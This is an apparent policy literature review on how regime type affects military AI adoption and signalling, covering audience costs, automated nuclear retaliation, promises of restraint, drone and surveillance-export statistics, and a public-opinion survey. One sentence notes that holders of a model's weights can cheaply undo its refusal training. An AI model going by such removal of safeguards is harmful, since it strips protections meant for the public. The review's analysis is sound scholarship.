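Democracies can share both costs and data with their allies. Their lead in talent is less secure, because high salaries also attract engineers and a democracy can lose this advantage by restricting immigration. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) lists effective governance and regulation, along with talent, data and computing power, among the factors that determine military competitiveness. A state can be governed effectively with limited democracy, as Singapore is.

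### Predictions by actor type

These theories mainly concern states, but they also have implications for AI firms and armed groups. AI firms have the engineers and data that armed forces lack, so they should gain bargaining power as governments grow more dependent on them. How much they gain should depend on whether governments can switch to a competitor. For armed groups, Black and colleagues worry about new capabilities that could offset the superiority of state armies, with biological weapons as the worst case. Adoption-capacity theory suggests that armed groups will mostly use cheap tools already on the market, unless a sponsor supplies others.

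The table divides autocracies by how much their rulers fear a coup, because most of the mechanisms depend more on that fear than on the absence of elections. The credibility of each actor's threats, including the "audience costs" that elected leaders may face, is a separate matter.

| Actor | Should adopt readily | Should resist or use badly | Where it should gain an advantage | Rival explanation |
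|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Machines that spare its soldiers; systems it can share with allies | Weapons that choose targets without approval; tools that need citizens' private data | Long contests, if outsiders can expose faults and engineers can fix them | Wealth, foreign talent and access to chips |
| Autocracy with little fear of a coup and a strong foreign enemy | Most applications, perhaps including some delegated command | Analysis that contradicts official policy | Early deployment, with battlefield performance close to a democracy's | The foreign threat itself |
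| Autocracy whose ruler fears a coup | Surveillance of officers; autonomous forces under personal control | Shared data networks, realistic exercises and delegated command | Staying in power at home more than winning abroad | Poverty or a shortage of recruits |
| AI firm | Its own models, throughout its work | Military uses that its staff or home government oppose | Bargaining with governments that cannot replace it | The number of competing suppliers |
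| Armed group or proxy | Cheap commercial tools that need little reorganisation | Systems that need large data sets, servers or expert maintenance | Surprise attacks before states adapt | A sponsor's money and technology |

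## Theories of how threats and promises about AI become believable

An armed force can use AI well and still gain little from it in a crisis, because a rival may not know what the systems can do or may doubt that the government would use them. Promises are hard to believe for a similar reason. A government can say that it keeps a human in charge of its weapons whether or not it does. Signalling theory is about when such statements deserve belief, and some versions of it imply that democracies have an advantage in being believed.

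### Why AI is hard to signal with

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a computer program. Two identical drones may run different software, so that one waits for a human's approval before attacking and the other does not. An inspector who read the code would learn only what the drone was running that day, since engineers could install another version overnight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

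Proving that a capability exists can also destroy its value. A government that reveals how its software recognises tanks helps the enemy design decoys, and one that demonstrates a cyber weapon shows its rival which flaw to repair. Displaying a missile in a parade reduces its value much less. An exercise in which drones find a hidden target reveals less than the code would, but foreign observers cannot easily tell whether the organisers faked the result.

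Promises not to have something are the hardest to verify. A rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no secret ones exist. According to Patell and Guest, ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

### Four kinds of costly signal

The usual way to make a threat or promise believable is to send a costly signal, one that a liar would be unwilling to send. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts these signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and by whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Earlier theory covered only two of the four combinations, sunk costs and tied hands. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University.

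| Signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | Years of verification, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now | A sender that keeps its word recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose reasoning people can follow |

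Reducible costs are the least intuitive of these. Quek's main example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters are expensive, but they reduce the country's losses if war comes, so a government that means to fight recovers some of their value. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, and Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. Both steps reduced the harm the United States would suffer if it carried out its threat, but neither improved its odds of winning. In the AI example, a military that intends to keep officers in charge will presumably get some use out of a model they can understand, while one that plans to remove them will have wasted much of the money.

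Spending on testing facilities does little to distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones, because any military that wants its weapons to work has a reason to build them. Patell and Guest make the same objection to treating research on obedient AI as a signal of restraint, since developers want obedient models anyway.

A signal can also harm its sender in unintended ways. CSET warns that American promotion of "democratic AI", which respects rights and privacy, could alienate partners that do not share those values and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. An autocracy that never makes such claims avoids these risks, but it also has fewer public commitments that others can hold it to.

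### Audience costs and the democratic advantage

The best-known argument that regime type matters for signalling is based on tied hands, the idea that public threats make it harder for a leader to back down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Bluffing leaders should therefore back down early, so one who keeps escalating is probably serious. If elections make it easier to punish a leader who retreats, a democracy's public threats should be more believable than an autocracy's.

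The political scientist Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that a party committee or a group of generals can punish an autocrat, much as voters can remove an elected leader, provided that they can coordinate and that foreigners can see the danger. On this view, rulers who have eliminated every rival make the least believable threats. *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* similarly measures a state's capacity for audience costs by whether alternative rulers are available and how hard it is to mobilise against the current one. It finds that this capacity varies among autocracies as well as between autocracies and democracies.

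Coup-proofing may weaken the army and make a ruler's threats less convincing. A dictator whose colleagues could plausibly remove him may be less secure in office but more believable in foreign policy.

Other critics doubt that audience costs matter much in any regime. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to escape them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. They found that audience costs played a secondary role in a few crises, where the public was already hawkish. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that the standard crisis data include many cases in which nobody made a clear threat, and that this makes democratic threats look more successful than they were. Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek cites, studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that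 audience costs were decisive in any of them.

The choice of crises is also a confounder, since democracies' threats may succeed because their leaders make them in easier crises. Democracies seldom have territorial disputes, which are especially likely to lead to war. *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace* (Gibler and Hutchison, 2011) argues that this lets democratic leaders choose the crises in which they make public threats.

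Military AI makes the democratic advantage even more doubtful. Voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise about classified software unless somebody exposes the breach. Even then, they may struggle to show that the promise was broken, because a phrase like "human control" can describe anything from an officer who studies each target to one who approves a list in seconds. The theory works better for a public threat to defend an ally than for a promise about how a targeting program operates.

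### Rules that send the signal

If audience costs are often small, governments need another way to show resolve. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a state commit in advance to how it will signal but stay free to decide whether to fight.

In their model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants, such as a piece of territory. A resolved defender values it enough to fight, an unresolved one would give it up, and the challenger does not know which it faces. The defender can "burn money" by incurring a sunk cost, such as that of a military exercise, or "burn bridges" by creating an audience cost. Some challengers want the territory so badly that they will attack even a resolved defender.

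One of the paper's numerical examples shows how much money a resolved defender must burn to make its resolve believable. The territory is worth 0.8 to an unresolved defender, and a challenger convinced that the defender is resolved would stay away 40 per cent of the time. An unresolved defender that passed for a resolved one would therefore gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 on average, so the resolved defender has to burn at least 0.32 to make imitation pointless.

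Now suppose the government adopts a rule, before it knows how much it will care about the territory, that it will hold an exercise if it turns out to be resolved and not otherwise. If it cannot break the rule, an unresolved government cannot imitate a resolved one, so the exercise need only be large enough for the challenger to notice. In the illustration, the smallest available signal lowers the government's payoff by 0.1.

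The rule can even reverse the usual meaning of the signal, so that not holding the exercise indicates resolve. If the defender has an 80 per cent chance of being resolved, requiring resolved governments to hold the exercise produces an average loss of 0.08, compared with 0.02 if unresolved governments must hold it instead.

Audience costs do better still if they are large enough (about 0.53 in this model). An unresolved defender would not risk making the threat, and a resolved one would fight rather than back down, so no one incurs the cost. If the largest possible audience cost is too small, unresolved defenders bluff and challengers test the threats. Some of those challengers face resolved defenders, so there are more wars than under the advance rule. In other versions of the model, a very large audience cost also causes more wars, because even unresolved defenders would rather fight than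 incur it.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or algorithms could make such a rule binding. They point to DEFCON, the American system of alert levels, which links the threat level to prearranged steps that rivals can see. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Russians would immediately notice any reduction in the alert, but also that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An algorithm might assess the situation and issue warnings or expend ammunition without killing anyone.

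In this argument, institutions matter more than money. When the cheapest visible action is enough to make a threat or promise believable, a poor state with binding laws can signal as well as a rich one. Countries whose executives obey inconvenient laws should have the advantage. The liberal part of V-Dem's index is closer to measuring this than the electoral part.

But the model makes the demanding assumption that the rule is unbreakable. A law can refer to observable events such as troop movements, but not easily to how much a cabinet privately cares about an ally. A government that lacks resolve would be tempted to misreport its resolve or suspend the law, especially under the reversed rule, which makes that government pay to reveal its weakness. An algorithm has the same problem if officials control its inputs. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment for future research.

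### Automation as commitment

An algorithm could also commit a state to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, examine this possibility for nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats are especially hard to believe because a state that attacks a nuclear-armed rival risks its own destruction, so the rival may reasonably suspect a bluff. The standard comparison is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that the first can no longer swerve.

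Governments have tried milder versions of this. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the article, notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. But an officer with that authority can still refuse to use it, while a computer will not take into account that a launch would be suicidal unless somebody programs it to.

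The closest historical precedent is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it could not, it treated them as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, so a human still made the final decision. The system may remain active in some form.

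Perimeter was built to guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack that killed the leadership, not to win a confrontation. Moscow also kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could not have strengthened Soviet threats in the way the theory describes. It shows that a state was willing to automate part of the retaliation process, but not that this automation made its rivals back down.

A simple calculation shows how automation might work as a threat. Suppose a target country would lose 60 in a war and 30 by conceding. It should concede if it thinks the chance of the other side carrying out the threat is above 0.5, since 0.5 × 60 = 30. But it thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that the other government is resolved enough to do so. Its expected loss from resisting is therefore 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is less than 30, so it resists.

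The threatening government then installs a system that has a 50% chance of launching if the target resists, whether or not the leader wants it to. This raises the probability of war if the target resists to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The expected loss from resisting is now 39, so the target concedes.

This assumes that the target is certain the system exists. If it believes this only with probability *q*, it puts the chance of war at 0.3 + 0.35*q* and concedes only if *q* is above about 0.57. Automation can therefore work without complete proof, but a rumour is not enough with these numbers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) also argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that complete proof is unnecessary, and their survey experiments with British politicians and citizens partly support the theory.

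But if the target resists anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the situation, war is now more than twice as likely. Suppose the system also has a 10 per cent chance of launching by mistake even after the target concedes, and the target again loses 60 in all from the resulting war. The target then needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the system exists before it concedes, because conceding no longer guarantees safety. If the chance of an accident is 30 per cent, the target has no reason to concede even if it is certain that the system exists. An unreliable system strengthens a threat only if the target believes that conceding will make the system safe.

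Such accidents are plausible. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning an error and did not pass it on. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in that position might trust the machine, a tendency called automation bias, or have no time to intervene. Hackers, including non-state groups, might also try to trigger a war between two of their enemies. A machine-learning system would have almost no real data on nuclear war to learn from.

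### Who can delegate, and who can prove it

An autocrat can probably hand a launch decision to a machine more easily than an elected leader, who would have to overcome objections from legislators, officers and perhaps courts. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a claim to have done so would also be more believable from an autocratic regime known to distrust its own military, because such a regime may consider a machine safer than a general. But leaders of every kind dislike giving up personal control, and this reluctance may be strongest in a ruler whose authority rests on making every important decision.

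Proving that the system exists is harder. A government would be reluctant to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation brings an advantage, governments also have a reason to claim they have automated when they haven't. To convince a target, a government could stage a test, stake its reputation on a public statement, or send a private message. The target might also learn the truth from spies or intercepted communications.

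Democracies may find it easier to prove their claims, because journalists, budget documents and opposition politicians can expose false ones, which also makes it harder for democracies to bluff. The states most able to automate a threat could therefore be the least able to prove they have done so, although good foreign intelligence would narrow the difference.

Military danger may influence a state's decision to automate more than regime type does. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a strike on its leadership, and any government with vulnerable forces might have the same fear. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a state losing a conventional war might take the risk out of desperation. A comparison of regimes would have to account for both motives.

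### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A state with a growing lead in AI may want to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest consider a scenario in which the United States seems likely to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, partly because it would require making a rival's nuclear weapons nearly harmless. But a rival that feared for its survival might attack first, and the United States could reduce that risk by promising restraint.

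Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by using its advantage to dominate a rival. To look peaceful, it first incurs a sunk cost of 30. When it later decides whether to attack, attacking would leave it with a net gain of 70, and holding back would leave it with a loss of 30. The 30 is gone either way, so the government attacks. Instalment costs fail to restrain it for the same reason. A tied-hands cost of 30 applies only if the government breaks its promise, but it would still gain 70 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The promise changes the government's behaviour only if the cost of breaking it exceeds 100.

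Sunk costs do not help the rival identify an aggressive government either. In Patell and Guest's model, aggressive and restrained governments both want to avoid an early attack, but the aggressive one has more to gain, so it will match whatever the restrained one spends.

AI makes this worse in two ways. The "power shift" problem is that a cost that looks enormous today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and other states might no longer be able to punish it. The "type shift" problem is that a government that is sincere today might change its mind once it had overwhelming power, or a different government might replace it. Elections regularly replace governments in democracies, though courts and legislation can bind successors to some extent. An autocrat may stay in power for decades but faces fewer obstacles to changing course.

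Domestic audience costs are also weaker for promises than for threats. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if the United States benefited. However, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Makito Takei that suggests audience costs can support assurances. Patell and Guest propose giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert operations. A law modeled on a 2014 bill that never passed could miss an AI attack that used no troops and ended in a day, because the bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that was expected to last more than a week. Congressional oversight has also fallen steeply since 2023, which gives rivals less reason to trust this kind of safeguard.

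Stronger mechanisms would make betrayal impossible or materially harmful to the state that commits it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that work only in response to aggression, or a system that cuts power to military data centres if it detects an American first strike. Each of these measures creates new problems. For example, an enemy might fake the evidence that triggers the power cut, and the United States might secretly build weapons without the restrictions. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

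Modest measures may still be useful because rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 20 if it attacked first, so it attacks only if it puts the risk of domination above 20 per cent. The rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. These estimates put the risk of domination at 24 per cent, so the rival attacks. If diplomacy and new laws lower the chance it assigns to abuse to 60 per cent, the risk falls to 18 per cent and the rival waits.

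### Firms and armed groups

Customers, investors and employees can punish AI firms for breaking a promise, although firms have no voters and cannot sign treaties. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily an actor can fake a signal of good intentions, and how the signal's meaning changes once people have an incentive to send it. If customers reward safety pledges, for instance, careless firms will make them too. An announced pause in releasing a model is more informative if it loses the firm money and outsiders can check it.

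Even a sincere firm cannot promise on behalf of its government, which may compel the firm to cooperate or may buy from a competitor. Foreign governments may not distinguish between the firm and its government anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as part of American state power. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* suggests that matching public and private messages can be a powerful signal, but also that companies may judge what they stand to lose differently from governments. Expensive data centres abroad, for example, can give a state leverage over the firm that owns them.

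An armed group with no fixed location has less to fear from retaliation, so its threats may be believable without any automation. Its followers and sponsor can also act as audiences, since a group that repeatedly backs down may lose recruits or funding. The group will find it harder to support claims about advanced AI, because it has few ways to demonstrate a weapon except by using it.

Armed groups have more difficulty making believable promises than believable threats, because a group can break a promise and continue under another name. If a foreign sponsor controls the group's software, the sponsor's promise to disable it may be more believable than the group's promise to stop using it, because the sponsor has territory and assets that others can threaten. However, the sponsor may prefer to deny that it has any control.

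## Statistical comparisons across countries

Nobody has measured how well armed forces use AI across enough countries to run a regression. Researchers have instead counted purchases of two related technologies, armed drones and AI surveillance, and asked which types of regime buy more of them. The answer depends largely on who is selling and on what the researchers compare the purchases with.

### Armed drones and Chinese supply

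Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory gives regime type only an indirect role, and his own drone data partly support this. In *Who's prone to drone*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tracked which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect until 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. Security threats such as terrorism did not fully explain which states pursued them, since states that sought status were also more likely to do so.

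*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), an article that Al Majalla republished, attributes the spread of armed drones to China's entry into the export market. Before 2011 only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019. Eleven of those bought from China, and nine of the 11 were non-democracies. Over the same years the United States sold armed drones only to France, because the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement on missile exports, discouraged sales of aircraft that could carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. China never formally joined the agreement and placed fewer conditions on how buyers used the drones.

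In the Al Majalla article, the three researchers calculate that non-democracies were over eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in this period. ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones* reports that non-democracies were over four times as likely to pursue them. If the two ratios are comparable, non-democracies that pursued armed drones were about twice as likely to get them as democracies that did so. Part of the difference therefore arose after countries had decided to seek drones, which fits an explanation based on supply. An explanation based only on autocrats' greater demand for drones would also have to account for the lack of a difference before 2011.

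These ratios rest on few cases, and the number of cases depends on definitions. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) confirmed armed drones in only 12 of the 95 countries with active military drone fleets, whereas the acquisition figures imply at least 21 owners by 2019. A country may have bought an armed drone without visibly operating it. Reclassifying a few countries could change the ratios considerably.

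The market has also changed since 2019. The United States loosened its reading of the 1987 agreement in July 2020. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* lists more than forty states with large armed drones, 22 of which acquired them after the start of 2021, more than in the whole of 2011–2019. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), from the same organisation, reports that China's exports of large drones have tailed off as Turkey took over the market, and that the Netherlands, Spain and Italy have armed drones bought from the United States. If Chinese supply caused the autocratic lead, the lead should have shrunk since 2019. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), which covers transfers up to September 2023, would allow a partial test.

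### Who uses AI surveillance

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, reported AI surveillance in 75 of the 176 countries he studied. He used news reports, company documents and other public sources, and counted facial recognition, "smart policing" software and "safe city" platforms, which connect a city's cameras and other sensors to a control centre. He reported AI surveillance in 51 per cent of liberal democracies, 41 per cent of electoral democracies, 41 per cent of electoral autocracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies.

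Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of adoption and that military spending is a better one. Forty of the fifty biggest military spenders (80 per cent) had AI surveillance, compared with 28 per cent of the other 126 countries. But he ranked countries by total spending, so the top fifty are mostly large or rich, and he did not adjust for size or wealth. The liberal democracies' lead might disappear if equally rich countries were compared.

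The 2019 index records only whether a country has the technology, so a democracy in which one town runs a few intelligent cameras counts the same as China. Its regime labels have the same names as V-Dem's but different definitions. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the index averages three democracy ratings and classifies any country that scores below 2.5 as a closed autocracy, whether or not it holds multiparty elections.

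Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, switched to V-Dem's own categories and found that 52 of the 97 countries with AI surveillance were democracies. At the time, V-Dem classed about half of the world's countries as democracies, so democracies and other countries had adopted the technology at similar rates. The rise from 75 countries to 97 may partly reflect the larger number of countries examined.

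In 2026 Feldstein and Joshi compared countries' scores for digital repression, which covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. The world average rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in the United States, Argentina and Italy as well as in China and Russia. Feldstein and Joshi consider AI a big factor in the rise, but the scores cannot confirm this because they also count repression that can be done without AI, such as internet shutdowns.

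### Two accounts of AI exports

Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that a buyer's regime type helped to explain American AI exports but not Chinese ones. The strongest predictors of American exports were the buyer's income per head and military spending, while Chinese firms sold to rich and poor countries of every regime type. They were testing many commentators' assumption that authoritarian countries buy AI from China and democracies buy it from the United States. They analysed datasets from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank using multinomial logit, a regression for outcomes with several categories, such as which supplier a country buys from.

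Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 1,636 deals in surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, from 2008 to 2021, and limited the main analysis to the 100 largest economies. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one had sold any surveillance AI to the other and compared this with trade in 16 categories of other advanced goods. They adjusted for both countries' GDP and the distance between them, and in some versions also for shared borders, trade agreements, language, religion and legal systems.

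China was an estimated 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to "autocracies and weak democracies" than to mature democracies, after allowing for its pattern of other exports. The standard error was 10 points, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The estimate for the United States was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The "autocracies and weak democracies" group includes every country below 7 on the Polity scale, an older democracy index, so some of these buyers hold competitive elections.

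The raw averages from the same data help to explain the clash.

| Surveillance-AI import deals per country, 2008–2021 | 48 mature democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

American firms made three times as many deals per country with mature democracies as with other countries, while Chinese deals were spread fairly evenly, which is roughly the pattern Unver and Ertan describe. But the mature democracies typically have economies about three times as large, and they also buy more of other advanced goods. When Beraja and colleagues adjust for both, they find no American preference for democracies but do find a Chinese preference for the other countries. They are asking whether surveillance AI goes to different customers than a country's other trade would suggest, while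 Unver and Ertan ask who buys from whom.

Differences in the data are a less convincing explanation for the main disagreement. Beraja and colleagues repeated their analysis using only deals from Carnegie's sources, one of the three collections that Unver and Ertan used, and got the same results. But they had first checked those sources, and could confirm an AI trade deal in only 313 of 1,300 citations. Differences in the data probably do explain a narrower disagreement. Unver and Ertan report that more countries import surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China, but Beraja and colleagues count 83 countries that bought from China and 57 that bought from the United States. Feldstein's 2019 figures were 63 for China and 32 for the United States. A reversal this large suggests that the datasets classify products differently.

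The claim that autocracies import more surveillance AI, which the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) repeats, has a similar comparison problem. Beraja and colleagues estimate that autocracies and weak democracies are 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other advanced goods from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap shrinks by 3.3 points to 0.5, so the two groups are about equally likely to import it once wealth and distance are held constant. Autocracies and weak democracies therefore import more surveillance AI only relative to their imports of other advanced goods. This agrees with Feldstein, and it means that regime type influences which supplier a country chooses more than whether it buys.

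The reasons for that choice are uncertain. American firms may have refused some customers, and three of the 23 in the data have published restrictions, the earliest in 2018. The Chinese pattern existed before then, though it was weaker. Chinese aid does not predict the sales either. Cheap credit might predict them, since Feldstein reports that Chinese firms often arrange soft loans for buyers such as Kenya, Laos and Uzbekistan. However, Beraja and colleagues had no data to test for hidden subsidies.

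### Unrest and state demand

Some governments may buy Chinese surveillance technology in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a deal in years when unrest was one standard deviation above its usual level. They found no such increase in the years before or after, in mature democracies, or in imports from the United States. These comparisons follow each country over time, but the estimates are only about twice their standard errors, and the measure of unrest counts news reports of events as mild as public "disapproval".

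Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the software caused the decline, and suggest that the purchases and the decline both resulted from governments tightening control. They find an association about as large for American surveillance AI, although it is less precisely estimated. This supports their caution about causation, and the supplier's nationality may have little to do with the decline.

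Earlier studies by the same team compared places within China, which share a national regime, so the regime cannot explain differences between them. Local unrest led police agencies to buy more facial recognition, and the purchases helped to suppress later unrest. The purchases also helped the suppliers, which could train their algorithms on government data, such as video from street cameras. Firms that won police contracts went on to develop more new products and became more likely to export.

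This is the best statistical evidence that an authoritarian institution can produce a technological advantage, because it traces the mechanism from demand to data to products. But a democracy that gave contractors the same footage might get similar results. Chinese AI firms receive generous subsidies, which may explain part of their advantage. Footage from street cameras also would not help an army much in war.

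### Computing power as a confounder

These studies could largely ignore computing power because a government that imports cameras or drones needs little of its own. Advanced military AI requires far more, and China, the most powerful authoritarian state, has a severe shortage of chips. American companies have repeatedly built the world's largest AI data centre, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI.

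The Chinese company Huawei makes its own AI chips but is short of the fast memory they need. Epoch AI estimates that the American chipmaker Nvidia's supply of this memory is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte, nearly 3 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028. Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

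The gap is so large that a Chinese success in military AI would reveal more about one-party rule than a failure would, because China would have succeeded despite a shortage of chips. The gap could narrow quickly if the United States allowed more chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

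Even with more countries, adjusting for computing power would not isolate the effect of regime type. The United States restricts chip sales to China because it regards China as a military rival, partly because of China's political system. If regime type affects access to chips, a regression that holds chips constant excludes part of regime type's effect. Geography and alliances also affect access, which is how the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, comes to host an American company's data centre. A regression that leaves chips out mixes these effects with those of regime type. Researchers need to report both versions and explain what each one measures.

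### Stand-ins for military AI

Surveillance systems and drones are the closest proxies for military AI that anyone has counted country by country, but neither is very close. Police forces use most of the surveillance systems, often against the government's own citizens, which is the use theory expects autocrats to favor most. An autocrat who embraces them might still refuse to let his generals share a data network. Human pilots flew most of the armed drones of the 2010s by remote control, so owning one is weak evidence of a country's use of AI. Drone Wars UK also finds more states using large armed drones for strikes inside their own borders (15) than against targets in other states.

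Both counts also exclude what happens after a purchase. Feldstein notes that the government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore, Pakistan, in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province stayed level or rose over the next several years. According to adoption-capacity theory, the difficulty is in reorganising to use a technology, which happens after delivery. Trade data also omit what countries make for themselves, and the United States and China make most of their own military AI.

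No public dataset of military AI by country appears to include regime type. The *Global Military AI Tracker*, updated in June 2026, lists 73 countries with documented military AI activity, 54 of which have a strategy or policy. It records partnerships with AI companies but not political institutions. A researcher could quickly add V-Dem democracy scores, but the combined data would show only which adopters have written policies, not what makes a country adopt military AI, because the tracker leaves out countries that have none.

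The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) identifies the countries with automatic air defences and with systems that protect tanks from incoming missiles, but it predates today's AI by years. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes every state's adoption of 31 weapons technologies over two centuries. The data are well suited to testing whether democracies generally adopt new weapons sooner, though most of the weapons, such as artillery and combat helicopters, have little to do with AI.

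### What secrecy does to the counts

Counts of this kind are higher where governments and companies publish more. Feldstein left out eight countries, including Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, because he had only anecdotal evidence of AI surveillance there. Case studies also depend on what is published. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six surveillance, policing and information-control systems across regimes, chosen partly because enough public information about them was available in English.

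A difference in openness could reverse Feldstein's ranking. If his method detected AI surveillance in 90 per cent of the liberal democracies that use it but only 60 per cent of the closed autocracies that do, the reported rates of 51 and 37 per cent would correspond to true rates of about 57 and 62 per cent. The order reverses whenever the chance of detection in a closed autocracy is less than about 73 per cent of the chance in a liberal democracy.

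Commercial publicity can bias the comparison the other way. Huawei advertises its safe-city projects, while a Western firm may prefer not to mention a sale to a dictator, which would make Chinese exports look more concentrated in autocracies by comparison. Beraja and colleagues removed American exports from the comparison and got very similar results. They also checked by hand 206 documents about Google that their software had rejected, and found only two missed deals. This shows that the software works well on published documents, but it cannot detect a contract that neither side announced. Such contracts may be the majority in military AI, where both sides usually have reason to keep quiet.

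## Experiments with people and simulations with language models

Secrecy distorts any count of what governments buy. Surveys and experiments avoid that problem because the researchers produce the data themselves. In an experiment, they can also randomly assign people different versions of a scenario, so that wealth, threat and geography cannot explain a difference between the groups. But researchers can learn about regime type from an experiment only if they vary the regime in the scenario or compare participants from different regimes. The main experiments on military AI do neither, and the closest study to a comparison of regimes is an opinion survey.

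### What nine publics accept

If voters find a weapon repugnant, an elected government has more reason than an autocrat to avoid it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The polling company Ipsos conducted the survey between 28 January and 2 March 2026.

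Three of the uses were non-lethal: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes during combat, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involved lethal force: identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during a battle, and controlling a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

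The table averages the published scores for each group of three, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Country | Non-lethal uses | Lethal uses | Gap | Autonomous weapon alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.26 | 0.23 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.36 | 5.24 | 0.12 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.24 | 5.07 | 0.17 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.14 | 4.87 | 0.27 | 4.65 |
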